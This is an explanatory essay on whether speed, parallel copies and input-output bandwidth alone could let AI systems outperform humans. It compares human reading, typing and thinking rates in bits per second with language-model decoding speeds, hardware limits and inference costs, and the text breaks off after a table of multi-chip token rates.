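# How speed and input-output bandwidth could give AI systems capabilities beyond those of humans

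## The argument and the terms it uses

Computers already do some kinds of mental work faster than people, and they take in and send out data faster than any person can. According to one argument about artificial intelligence (AI), these two advantages, speed and input-output bandwidth, could by themselves make an AI system more capable than humans, even if its judgement were never better than a competent person's. For example, suppose that a lawyer and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, each receive the same thousand-page case file and have one hour to report on it.

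At 300 words a page, the file runs to 300,000 words, or about 400,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) puts typical human reading speed at 6 tokens a second. At that rate, the lawyer would read 54 pages in the hour and need about eighteen and a half hours for the whole file, without pausing to think or take notes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, says that today's language models can take in several books in seconds. If the file fits into the model's context window (the most text it can take into account at once), the model has most of its hour left for writing and checking.

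A good lawyer would use the index to find the forty pages that matter instead of reading from front to back, and she might choose them better than the model could. That is an advantage in quality, meaning how good each step of thought or each result is, regardless of how fast it comes. Someone who argues from speed can accept that she has this advantage and still claim that a large enough difference in quantity outweighs it.

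### Speed, throughput and bandwidth

"Fast" can mean several things here, and confusing them easily leads to errors in the argument. Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps that must follow one another, such as the successive words of one line of reasoning. Throughput is the total work a system does per unit of time, including work done in parallel. A system can have high throughput and very low serial speed, mostly because many copies of a model can run at once. A copy is one running instance of a model, and many copies can use the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that hold what it has learned.

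A service that runs 1,000 copies of a model, each writing 10 tokens a second, has twenty times the throughput of a service that runs a single copy writing 500 tokens a second. If each service has to write 1,000 unrelated letters of 500 tokens each, the first finishes in 50 seconds and the second in almost 17 minutes. But if each has to write a 50,000-token proof in which every line depends on the line before, the second finishes in 100 seconds, while the first takes 83 minutes because only one of its copies can work at a time.

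Latency is the delay between a request or event and the response to it. Engineers measure it separately from throughput. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish the time until the first token of an answer, the time between later tokens, and capacity, the number of requests per second a service can sustain while keeping delays within set limits. They report that the throughput gains developers claimed for earlier systems often failed to appear in practice, because the systems achieved them only by making some users wait unacceptably long. They estimate that LoongServe, a research system for inputs of up to 500,000 tokens, would take thousands to tens of thousands of seconds to begin its answer. That delay could use up the model's whole hour with the case file, so "books in seconds" describes a well-equipped service with spare capacity, not every service that accepts long inputs.

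A channel is any connection through which a system receives information or acts, such as a conversation, a sensor, or an interface to another program. Its bandwidth is the amount of information that passes through it per second, in bits or tokens. When the lawyer reads, her input bandwidth is about 6 tokens a second. A channel with high bandwidth can still have high latency. For example, a van full of hard drives moves a lot of data per second, averaged over the trip, but none of it arrives for several hours.

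### How a language model reads, writes and acts

A language model handles a request in two phases. It reads the input in the phase called prefill, when the chip processes all the input tokens in parallel and computes how they relate to one another. It stores the results in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the same input again. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as compute-bound, meaning that the chip's arithmetic units are all busy and their speed limits how fast prefill runs. Computation grows faster than input length. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that a 32,000-token input takes four times as much computation as a 16,000-token one.

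A language model writes its output in the decoding phase, usually one token at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, so the model adds each new token to the text and repeats its calculation to produce the next. Models that "reason" write out intermediate steps in the same way before they answer, so most of their thinking also happens during decoding. The decoding rate is therefore a language model's closest equivalent to a serial speed of thought.

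Memory is the main limit on decoding speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the chip must fetch the model's weights for every new token, and that when it serves a single request, it uses each weight only once per fetch. The standard way to express this limit is the roofline model, in which the rate of useful arithmetic is at most min(*P*, *B* × *I*), where *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, *B* is the rate at which memory delivers data, and *I* is the number of operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches. For example, a chip might have, in round numbers, a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second and memory that delivers 4 trillion bytes a second. Decoding for one user involves about one operation per byte, so the chip performs about 4 trillion operations a second, or 0.4% of its peak.

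The remedy is to serve many users together. If the chip advances a hundred texts by one token each time it loads the weights, it does up to a hundred times the work in not much more time. The gain is less than a hundredfold because the chip also has to fetch a separate cache for each text. But no user gets an answer any sooner. On present hardware, throughput is therefore much easier to increase than serial speed.

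An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings, receives a response, and uses that response to choose its next action. When the agent is a language model, this loop usually runs through text. The model writes a command, waits while an ordinary program carries it out (by searching the web or testing code, for example), and reads the result as new input before writing the next command.

Suppose an agent needs 100 such steps for a job, and in each it writes for 20 seconds and then waits 10 seconds for the result. The job takes 50 minutes. If its developers make the writing ten times faster, the job takes 20 minutes, a speed-up of 2.5. (Speed-up is how many times faster a system finishes the same work than its comparator, measured in clock time.) The waiting has become a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole job because it does not get faster when the rest of the work does.

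### Where the argument comes from

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out an early version of the idea in 1985, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named it the "speed explosion". Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI systems of human ability take over this work and run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed would pass every finite limit within four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, but he thinks human thought is unlikely to run anywhere near the physical limits, which would leave a lot of room for acceleration.

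Chalmers also distinguishes the speed explosion from the better-known "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines better than people at designing machines would design still better ones. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) makes the same distinction. Chalmers thinks either explosion could happen without the other, and he assumes that more speed alone does not count as more intelligence. That assumption makes the argument from speed harder, because its proponents have to explain how a system that is only faster can do things that people cannot. Their task is easier than his in another respect, because they need only a large and lasting lead, not runaway growth.

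Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, made the first of the inventories that matter here. He sorts the possible advantages of a mind that runs on a computer into four groups:

- **Hardware:** greater serial speed, greater parallel power and more memory.
- **Self-improvement:** better algorithms, new mental modules and control over its own motivation.
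- **Co-operation:** copying, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills.
- **Human handicaps:** the biases and computational limits of human reasoning, which a digital mind might escape.

The argument from speed and bandwidth draws only on the hardware and co-operation groups, since a system that redesigned itself or shed human biases would be gaining in quality. Sotala argues that even small differences in speed matter, since a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year. But he says that copying helps only if there is hardware to run the copies on. He also says that recent gains in computing power had come more from parallel processing than from serial speed, so extra power might let a mind consider more things at once without letting it think any faster.

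The most widely used terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three possible forms of intellect far beyond a human's. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many general fields far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

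Speed and numbers are not interchangeable in this scheme. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, illustrates this with a search for a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* points out that a machine held to human speed could still be a quality superintelligence. The argument from speed and bandwidth is that AI systems could be superintelligent in the speed and collective forms, and it is meant to work without assuming superhuman quality.

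### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. **If a digital system can do a piece of mental work at all, engineers can make it do that work much faster than a person.** The traditional support is that electronic components switch far faster than neurons. Genewein and colleagues add that more computing power can speed up a machine's internal processing, either by quickening the sequence of steps or by running more of them side by side. Only the quickening helps with work like the 50,000-token proof.

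2. **A digital system can take in far more information per hour than a person, and it can use what it takes in.** Text is only part of this: Bostrom's list of digital advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, includes the possibility of adding millions of sensors. The doubtful part is use. A model that reads all thousand pages and overlooks the one that decides the case has gained nothing by reading quickly. There is a deeper worry too, which Genewein and colleagues take from Neil Lawrence. He argues that people form deep models and abstractions because their channels are so narrow, and that a machine with wide channels may never need to. Training on human text seems to give models human abstractions to some degree, they reply, but they leave open whether it gives them enough.

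3. **A digital system can act through many channels and in many copies at once, and the copies can pool what they learn.** A person needs two or three decades before doing productive work, as Sotala observes, while a copy of a digital mind costs no more than the hardware it runs on. In the passage that AI Impacts reprint, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He adds that this requires a shared format for storing knowledge, which not every pair of machine minds would have.

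4. **More work per hour, of no better quality, reaches results that people could not reach.** "Could not" has a weak sense and a strong one. Nobody can read the case file in an hour, but anyone can read it in a week, and the premise is easy to accept if it concerns only deadlines. It is much more contentious if it means results that people would never reach, however long they worked. Human groups offer some support for the weak sense: in AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, one way for a group to surpass an individual is simply to do the same cognitive work at a higher rate, as a large accounting firm does.

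5. **These advantages multiply one another, and steps that stay slow do not cancel them.** A hundred copies at ten times human speed would do a thousand times the work of one person, provided that the work divides cleanly and nothing outside holds it up. Plenty might. The physical world runs in real time, Genewein and colleagues note, and an experiment that no computer can simulate well enough takes as long as it takes.

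The conclusion is that a system with only human-level judgement could outperform both people and their organisations. Organisations are much harder to outperform, because a company or a research field already has many minds working in parallel. But they are slow. Sotala argues that adding members to an organisation increases its parallel speed but not its serial speed, and *Superintelligence 5* notes how slowly firms and governments move compared with the people in them. Genewein and colleagues think that running more instances of the same system, without making any of them more intelligent, could be enough to staff large digital organisations that are collectively much more capable. They set a high threshold for superintelligence, under which a system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps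 ten times faster.

Some premises matter more to the argument than others. A single very fast system might outwork people without any copies, and a million slow copies might do so without any gain in serial speed, so a shortfall in speed, intake or copying weakens the argument without necessarily defeating it. Premises 4 and 5 are both necessary. If extra work of the same quality never leads to new results, or if slow steps cancel out the time that fast ones save, no amount of speed or bandwidth will make the conclusion true.

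## How fast people take in and give out information

The lawyer's reading speed of 6 tokens a second was slightly high. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report that young adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 5.3 tokens a second. Listening is slower. Guidelines for narrating lessons in English recommend 160 words a minute, which Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use as their measure of comfortable listening.

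Most people type even more slowly than they speak. In 2018 a team in Finland analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers and found an average of 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). Only a small fraction of the volunteers reached 120. So the average person reads almost five times as fast as they type, and could roughly triple their output by dictating.

### How to turn a speed into bits

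To compare typing with playing a video game or moving a cursor, researchers measure all three in bits, because words per minute apply only to typing. One bit is the information a person gains by learning the result of a fair coin toss. If someone could take any of several actions, and *p* is the probability of each one, the uncertainty about what they will do is the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. With eight equally likely actions, the entropy is 3 bits.

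Take a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. If the keyboard had 32 keys and each were equally likely, every keystroke would carry 5 bits and the typist would produce 50 bits a second. But English is very predictable. After "keyboar" almost any reader can supply the next letter, so that letter carries almost no information. Zheng and Meister use an estimate from 1951 by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English text carries only about 1 bit per character. The sum is then:

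2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Expert typists depend on this predictability, since their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that in the next second the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters. This is again about 10 bits, since ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes.

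The method counts only differences that matter to the task. Whether a finger presses a key for 91 or 92 milliseconds doesn't change the text, so it adds no information. The information is *I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*), where *A* stands for the person's actions and *C* for the task and everything they have done so far. Someone who has the manuscript can predict every keystroke of a perfect typist, so the second term is zero. Mistakes such as typos make that term larger, which lowers the rate.

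At one bit per character, reading at 238 words a minute comes to about 20 bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate 28 to 45 bits a second from eye movements, since the eye rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters each time. That would mean reading at 340 to 540 words a minute, well above the measured average, so 20 bits a second is the safer figure for ordinary reading. People can skim at 700 words a minute, but they understand less.

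The figure for speech is the least settled. An analysis of recordings in 17 languages, which both papers cite, found that speech carries about 39 bits a second in all of them, because speakers of faster languages pack less information into each syllable. The character count gives 13 bits a second for English at 160 words a minute. Part of the gap arises because the analysis of recordings counted much of the redundancy in language as information. Zheng and Meister accept that the true rate is below 39.

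Reaction time measures latency. A person who presses the only key when the only lamp lights up makes no choice, so this simplest kind of reaction has no bit rate. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick gave people between two and ten lamps, each with its own key, and lit the lamps in random order. Reaction times were hundreds of milliseconds and rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. In later experiments, people processed such choices at about 5 bits a second. At that rate, going from two lamps to eight adds 2 bits to the choice and about 0.4 seconds to the response.

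| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reading, average | 238 | about 20 |
| Comfortable listening | 160 | 13 |
| Speaking, 17 languages | – | 39, with much redundancy left in |
| Typing, average | 51 | about 4 |
| Typing, expert | 120 | 10 |
| Choosing which key to press | – | about 5 |

### The claim that people run at 10 bits a second

Blindfolded speedcubing suggests that slow fingers are not the only reason typists are slow. Zheng and Meister chose the task because it separates perception from movement. A competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits during the inspection, or 11.8 bits a second, with very little movement. Competitors also tend to split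 their time about evenly between inspecting and turning. If hands were the main limit, the turning should take much longer.

Memory contests give similar numbers. The record for memorising binary digits in five minutes is 1,467, which is 4.9 bits a second. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits a second. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft reach 1,000 actions a minute at the height of a battle. Many of their keypresses repeat the same few commands, so 1 bit per action is a generous estimate, and it gives under 17 bits a second.

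Zheng and Meister conclude from measurements like these, made over most of a century, that people act on information at about 10 bits a second. The senses collect far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million cone cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits a second. That is about 100 million times as much as a person uses. They call this ratio the sifting number, and nobody has explained it.

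The figure of about 10 bits a second is rough. Rates in the survey run from about 5 bits a second for memorised digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects in half a second, and many of the higher ones come from champions. An error of that size hardly matters if a machine is thousands of times faster than a person, but it matters a great deal if the machine is only ten times faster.

In a published Comment, which Xie and Alanwar summarise, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei and his co-author Pruszynski object to the figure. They accept that deliberate thought seems to be this slow, but they say the figure leaves out the signals that steer the body without conscious attention. Standing, walking and recovering from a trip all depend on these signals. By their account, the signals occupy most of the central nervous system's neurons and make up most of the information a person handles.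 Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He agrees with Zheng and Meister about conscious tasks, and called their argument "pretty airtight".

The two sides count different things. When a speedcuber turns one face of the cube, Zheng and Meister count the choice of which face to turn. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski would also count the signals that position the fingers, hold the grip and correct a slip. A calculation by Paradromics, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces, shows how much this can change the result. If each of 14 joint groups can take 10 positions, and all are recorded 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. But the calculation treats every position as equally likely at every moment, although an elbow can't move to just any position in a tenth of a second. It also counts differences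 in posture that don't affect what the person is doing. And the company has a commercial interest in the idea that people have more to transmit than their hands and mouths can convey. The estimate is better treated as an illustration of how sensitive these counts are than as a rival measurement.

Xie and Alanwar use the 10-bit figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice, which language models also imitate. That restriction seems right for comparing a lawyer or a programmer with a model, but it would badly understate what a person does if the comparison were with a robot that has to walk across a building site.

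### How fast people think

Zheng and Meister doubt that people think much faster than they can speak or move their hands. Their example is the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. If the guesser usually wins, the thinker was choosing from at most about a million things (2²⁰). The thinker makes that choice in a few seconds, which is a rate of 10 bits a second or less. But this estimate counts only the final choice. A player who settles on "lighthouse" may have first considered and rejected a dozen other ideas.

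There is better evidence that deliberate thought is serial. People who face two tasks at once have to delay the second until they have dealt with the first, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A few researchers have estimated how much information the conscious stream as a whole carries. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate from the 1980s of at most about 40 bits a second, while *The restless brain*, an article on the brain's spontaneous activity, puts such estimates at 100 or less. These figures are rough, but all are far below the rate at which the senses take in information.

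To compare people with language models, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses a rate of 380 words a minute for human thought. This figure is for condensed inner speech and comes from a study by Korba. The same study gives about 4,200 words a minute when the condensed phrases are expanded into full sentences. The first figure is a little over twice the speed at which a narrator speaks, and the second is about 26 times that speed.

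The elevenfold difference comes from what counts as a word. Someone leaving the house might think "keys, coat" to mean "I had the keys in my hand when I came in, so they are probably in my coat." The condensed count includes only those two words, while the expanded count includes the whole sentence, although the person never thought most of its words. Which count to use depends on how the model reasons. If it reasons in full sentences, the fair comparison is with the expanded figure, and its speed advantage is one-eleventh of what the condensed figure implies. If it reasons in clipped notes, the condensed figure of 380 is a closer match. Either comparison relies on one study, which is limited evidence.

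Some thinking may not involve words. Xie and Alanwar report that adults with little inner speech do worse at rhyme judgements and at holding words in memory, but equally well on other tasks. People who have lost most of their language to brain damage can still do arithmetic and algebra. We therefore don't know how closely the speed of inner speech, measured in words per minute, matches the speed of thought.

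### Lawrence's embodiment factor

Neil Lawrence, whose worry about wide channels came up under premise 2, has tried to express the difference between people and computers as a single ratio. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

Lawrence assumes that a desktop computer performs about 10 billion operations a second and communicates about 1 billion bits a second, a ratio of 10. For a person, he assumes about 10¹⁸ operations and 100 bits a second, a ratio of 10¹⁶. A person can therefore communicate almost none of what their brain computes, while a computer can communicate a good part of what it computes. Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine in a car with bicycle-width tyres, whose driver needs extraordinary control to use any of that power.

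Lawrence concludes that limited bandwidth has shaped human intelligence. People can't share their states of mind directly, so each person has to keep a private model of everyone else and use the few bits available to keep the models in line. Someone who comes home to a grieving partner and silently makes their favourite hot drink communicates a great deal with almost no information, because the two already know so much about each other. Machines don't face this constraint, and Lawrence doesn't expect them to become like people. He thinks the danger lies in non-sentient systems that influence people's behaviour without their noticing.

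The figure of 10¹⁶ depends on the brain's computing power, which nobody knows. Lawrence says it is hard to estimate and puts a question mark beside it in his table. As a stand-in, he uses the power a computer would need to simulate a brain, which could be far more than the brain itself uses for thinking. *Artificial Stupidity*, an article on what would make machines our equals, reports an estimate of about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, based on a comparison with robot vision, and Bostrom's upper limit of about 10¹⁷ operations. If we treat these units as equivalent and keep Lawrence's 100 bits a second, the factor falls to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵, which is still at least a hundred billion times the computer's.

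The computer's side of the ratio looks weaker to me, because Lawrence counts the raw capacity of a network connection for the machine but only meaningful information for the person. The example chip from the previous section performs about 4 trillion operations a second while it writes for one user. If it writes 50 tokens a second, its output is about 200 bits a second, counted the same way as the typist's, and its embodiment factor is about 2 × 10¹⁰. On a logarithmic scale, that is closer to Lawrence's figure for a person than to his figure for a desktop computer. His factor of 10 fits machines that send stored data directly to one another, but not a model that has to communicate in prose.

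### Could brain-computer interfaces widen the channel?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records signals from the nervous system and turns them into commands or text, and some also send signals back in. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to give people a high-bandwidth connection to AI, because communicating through the fingers is too slow. If that worked, it might close part of the gap between people and AI systems that the argument from speed and bandwidth depends on.

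So far, brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) have restored lost abilities without exceeding normal ones. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute in 2021, or 1.5 bits a second, and another that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute in 2023. By the same count, the second reached about 5 bits a second, which is a large gain for someone who cannot speak but half the rate of an expert typist. Simpler devices do much worse. In 2026, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 0.32 to 0.47 bits a second for people pointing at targets with the BCI, against 4.78 to 6.37 with an ordinary mouse. This result doesn't indicate what the best implants can do, but it shows that connecting a person's signals to a computer doesn't by itself make the person faster.

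Better hardware should raise these numbers, but researchers disagree about where they will level off. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits a second, and that he might as well use a telephone. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang (2026) gives a more detailed reason to expect a ceiling. Jiang separates three quantities that people call bandwidth: how many neural signals the device can record, how many distinct brain states a computer can decode from them, and how much the person means to express. Adding electrodes directly increases the number of signals recorded, but it increases how much the person means to express only until the person becomes the limiting factor.

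When someone with a speech implant prepares a sentence, several candidate words may be active in their brain, along with words they are reading and words they have decided not to say. A device with more electrodes will pick up more of all of these, and either the user or the computer must still decide which ones count as speech. If the user decides, the rate depends on how fast they can choose and confirm. Letting the computer decide speeds up the output, but some of it may be the computer's guess rather than the user's message. Jiang accepts that good prediction can bring gains by saving the user from selecting every word, but he expects those gains to shrink as devices improve.

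Another argument comes from evolution. Jiang notes that mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume while the frequencies of their main rhythms have hardly changed, perhaps because all brains must coordinate with muscles that work at about the same speed. A brain that evolved to control a body may have no faster stream of intentions for a better output device to carry. This is an inference rather than a measurement, and Jiang acknowledges that the existing rates all come from people using natural bodies and that a faster internal stream remains possible.

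Sending information into the brain faces a similar difficulty. Retinal implants feed camera signals to the surviving cells of a blind person's eye. After decades of work, all the patients who received them were still legally blind when Zheng and Meister wrote. Zheng and Meister suggest having a computer describe the scene aloud instead, since a person would extract only about 10 bits a second from the scene anyway. Skills look even harder to transfer. A pianist's ability depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and years of correcting her own mistakes, so copying her brain activity into someone else's brain would not give that person her technique. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could deliver purely factual knowledge, which is what a lawyer with a thousand pages to read would need most.

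## How fast a digital system can think

Engineers can always give a machine new hardware, even if an implant never makes a person think faster. Premise 1 relies on this, and its traditional support is the gap in speed between neurons and electronic components. Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second and the speed of a modern processor at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Signals move along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, while light can carry them between processors at up to 300 million metres a second. If thought also sped up ten million times, a machine would get through a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

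No existing AI system comes close to that. The chips run at billions of cycles a second, but the largest language models often write fewer than a hundred tokens a second. Most of the hardware's ten-million-fold speed advantage is lost before the model produces text.

### The dispute over clock speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a more cautious version of the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. They take 100 spikes a second as the rate of an unusually fast neuron and suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike. A machine could then run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a brain:

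1 billion operations per second ÷ 1,000 operations per spike ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000

Some readers called the book's claim a plain error. A neuron receives signals through roughly 1,000 synapses, so imitating one spike takes at least 1,000 multiplications, each involving thousands of transistors. The book's defenders replied that this objection counts total work, while the claim is about serial speed. A thousand circuits can do a thousand multiplications at once. Adding the results in pairs then takes ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the multiplication step and each round of addition take about eight clock cycles, the whole job takes fewer than 100 cycles, well within the book's allowance of 1,000.

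The defenders are right about the arithmetic, at least if a neuron does little more than add up its inputs. But they assume a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in the brain, which nobody makes. The book says its estimate holds even for modern hardware. That is defensible if "modern hardware" means transistors, but false if it means AI chips running modern language models. Much of the disagreement came from people reading the phrase in these two ways.

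Another argument that digital systems could think faster than brains is based on energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and evolution seems to have kept it slow to save power, while chips have a power density roughly 10,000 times higher. This suggests that a machine could do far more work in the same space. But engineers can use the extra power to run more operations in parallel as easily as to run them in quicker succession, so the comparison is better evidence for higher throughput than for higher serial speed.

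### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, had already disputed the comparison in a 2024 post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He argued that a clock cycle is far shorter than any useful piece of work a chip does. On Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI, a cycle lasts less than a nanosecond, but reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. With these and other delays, the chip needs about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles, for even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a language model's work.

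A multiplication big enough to keep the chip busy takes longer, about 100 microseconds. A typical language model has about 100 layers, and each layer contains at least two multiplications that must happen in order. The time per token is then:

100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens per second

That is the rate for each user, no matter how many users the chip serves at once. Erdil compared this with the brain, which by one estimate does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100, the A100's successor. Since a leading model of the time needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, that much computing could in principle run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that their real advantage was in working in parallel.

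The weak point in this calculation is the figure of 100 microseconds, which assumes that each multiplication uses the chip efficiently. An operator willing to leave most of the chip idle could get closer to the minimum of 4.5 microseconds. At that minimum, two hundred multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. The figure of 50 tokens a second therefore describes economical service on the chips of the day, and much higher speeds were possible at a higher price.

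In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed a much more extreme design, in which every weight has its own multiplier. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, and the engineer estimated that it could run about a million times faster than the brain. Erdil replied that a chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, perhaps enough for a brain-like system, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the chip's clock could not run faster than about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer answered that a real design would use thousands of small chips with optical links, but that nobody would build it because slower hardware shared among many users earns more from the same silicon.

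Another commenter suggested a modest version of premise 1, in which any machine-learning system that matches people at a task can also do it significantly faster. Erdil offered chess as a counterexample. In 1997, programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more thinking time to match the best humans, and Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play about as well as Garry Kasparov at normal speed. Those programs relied on hand-written search instead of machine learning, so they don't refute the commenter's claim, but they show that a machine can have an ability for some time before it can use it at a useful speed. Ordinary computers later caught up, as premise 1 would lead us to expect.

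The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the most optimistic case for speed in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*. His example is a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote a program in 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens a second, on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. He lists ten ways to cut the time further. Engineers could run the chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling, etch a finished model permanently into silicon, or compute with light. A programming language designed for models would need fewer tokens, and a model could learn to compress its reasoning into terse notes or reason without words. If all of these worked together, he would not be surprised to see the task take 10 milliseconds.

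That would be another 150-fold increase, but the figure is a guess, because nobody has combined these techniques. Several of them also replace the model with a smaller or simpler one, which may give worse answers. Gwern's claim that no law of nature limits thought to human speed is better supported. Erdil's calculation doesn't conflict with it, since he was describing the machines of 2024.

### Why decoding is slow, and what faster decoding costs

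Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, turns the memory limit on decoding into a time per token. For one chip and short texts, it is

time per token = max(*pN* ÷ *B*, 2*Nb* ÷ *C*)

where *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes that each one occupies, *B* the number of bytes per second that the memory delivers, *b* the number of users the chip serves together, and *C* its arithmetic operations per second. The left-hand term is the time to read every parameter once. The right-hand term is the time for the arithmetic, which needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each user. The two processes overlap, so the slower one sets the pace.

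A chip that reads 3 trillion bytes a second takes 10.3 milliseconds to read a model with 31 billion parameters of one byte each. The chip has to read all the parameters to produce each token, so it can give one user at most 97 tokens a second. If it can do 1,000 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic for one user's token takes only 62 microseconds. The chip could therefore serve about 167 users at once before the arithmetic took longer than reading the parameters, but none of them could get more than 97 tokens a second.

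The obvious solution is to divide the model among many chips, so that each has less to read. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt works out how much this could speed up a forward pass, which is one trip through the model. He treats the model as a series of matrix multiplications, cuts each matrix into square blocks *m* numbers wide, and puts each block on its own chip. The chips process tokens for *b* users at once.

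Each chip then has about *m*²*b* multiplications to do. It also has to move about *m*² numbers for its block of the matrix and *mb* numbers for the users' data. Arithmetic therefore grows faster than data movement as *m* and *b* increase, and the chip is fully busy only when both reach a threshold that depends on its design. Suppose an operator starts at the threshold and divides both *m* and *b* by *k*:

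- **Arithmetic:** each chip has *k*³ times less to do.
- **Data movement:** each chip has only *k*² times less to move, so movement now sets the pace and the arithmetic units work 1/*k* of the time.
- **Serial speed:** each multiplication finishes *k*² times sooner.
- **Throughput:** there are *k*² times as many chips, serving 1/*k* as many users at *k*² times the speed. Total output rises *k*-fold, so output per chip falls *k*-fold.

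For example, suppose 100 chips serve 200 users at 50 tokens a second each, so each chip produces 100 tokens a second. With *k* = 2, the operator uses 400 chips to serve 100 users at 200 tokens a second each, so each chip produces 50 tokens a second. Getting four times the speed for twice the cost per token would be a very good bargain.

Steinhardt estimated that a cluster of A100s could do each multiplication in 4 to 5 microseconds by spreading it over 512 to 2,048 chips. DeepMind's Chinchilla model needs 160 multiplications in a row for each token, so a token would take about 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1,400 tokens a second. Erdil's floor of 4.5 microseconds implies a similar speed. But Steinhardt's rule leaves out the delay when chips exchange results, and he says the rule stops working once this delay dominates.

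Erdil later showed that the delay dominates quite early. After each multiplication the chips have to combine their partial results, and the exchange takes longer as more chips take part. With four exchanges per layer, his simplest model gives

time per token = 8*Lt*(√*n* − 1) + *pN* ÷ (*nB*)

where *L* is the number of layers, *t* is the delay between one chip and the next (about a microsecond) and *n* is the number of chips. More chips shorten the reading time but lengthen the waiting time. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers and two bytes per parameter, on H100 chips.

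| Chips | Reading parameters | Waiting for other chips | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (if the model fitted) | 42 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | about 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | about 160 |

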